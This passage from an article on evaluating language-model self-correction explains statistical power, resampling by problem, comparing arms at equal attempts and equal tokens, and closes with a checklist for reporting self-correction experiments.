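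Small tests can miss an effect of this size. With 200 problems and the same proportions, feedback would solve 20 problems that resampling missed, and resampling would solve 11 that feedback missed, for a p-value of 0.15. İşcan calculated in advance that his two main comparisons had 72 and 83 percent chances of detecting effects as large as those in an earlier experiment. For effects half that size, the chances fell to between 16 and 38 percent. A nonsignificant result in such an experiment doesn't show that two arms perform equally well.

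Repeated runs help reduce random variation. In one example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, averaging each model's results over five training checkpoints raised the difference between two models from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. But ten runs on 100 problems provide less information than one run on 1,000 problems, because the runs share the same questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analyzing model tests, notes that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times as large as those that don't.

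The usual remedy is to resample by problem, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with differently worded versions of the same question. In the 1,000-problem example, software draws 1,000 problems at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and keeps every arm and every run for each problem drawn. It then recalculates the excess, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. If several problems are near-copies, the software should draw them as a group.

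Finally, equal numbers of attempts can use very different numbers of tokens, so the laboratory should compare the arms at equal attempts and at equal tokens. Aphale and Singh recorded every model call, then replayed the records under fixed budgets of prompt and answer tokens. A call counted only if its prompt and the longest answer allowed would fit within the remaining budget. In their study, advice to the robot programmer beat blind resampling by 15.9 points with 2,000 tokens and by 14.7 with 5,000, so its advantage didn't depend on counting attempts.

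### A reporting checklist

Kamoi and colleagues included a checklist for self-correction research in their 2024 survey. For a claim that a model can correct itself, it requires researchers to say which kind of self-correction they are testing, use strong first prompts and keep the correct answers out of the loop. For a claim that the method beats other methods, it also requires strong baselines of comparable cost. The list below adds to those requirements:

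| What to report | Status |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with a checker | Established |
| Whether the oracle selects retries, informs the model or ends the loop | Proposed here as three separate disclosures |
| First prompts as complete as the revision prompts | Established |
| Blind resampling with the same stop rule and number of attempts | Established in research on program repair, but rare elsewhere |
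| Placebo feedback and guidance from the start | Used in a few recent studies |
| All four before-and-after counts without an oracle | Established, though many papers still omit them |
| Unreadable answers before and after revision | Used in a few recent studies |
| Excess over blind resampling at every k, with the main k fixed in advance | Proposed here as a standard measure |
| Round success rates against fresh attempts on the same unsolved problems | Proposed here |
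| Paired tests, intervals resampled by problem, and both attempts and tokens | Established methods, used unevenly |
| Hidden tests for the final score | Established |

The full set of arms is also a proposal. Aphale and Singh came close to it with their robot programs, but had no arm in which the model reviewed its own answers without knowing which had failed.

Few laboratories will need every arm for every claim. Comparing real feedback with blind resampling is enough to test whether feedback is useful. To test whether a model corrects itself, a laboratory can run only the no-oracle arm and its control.
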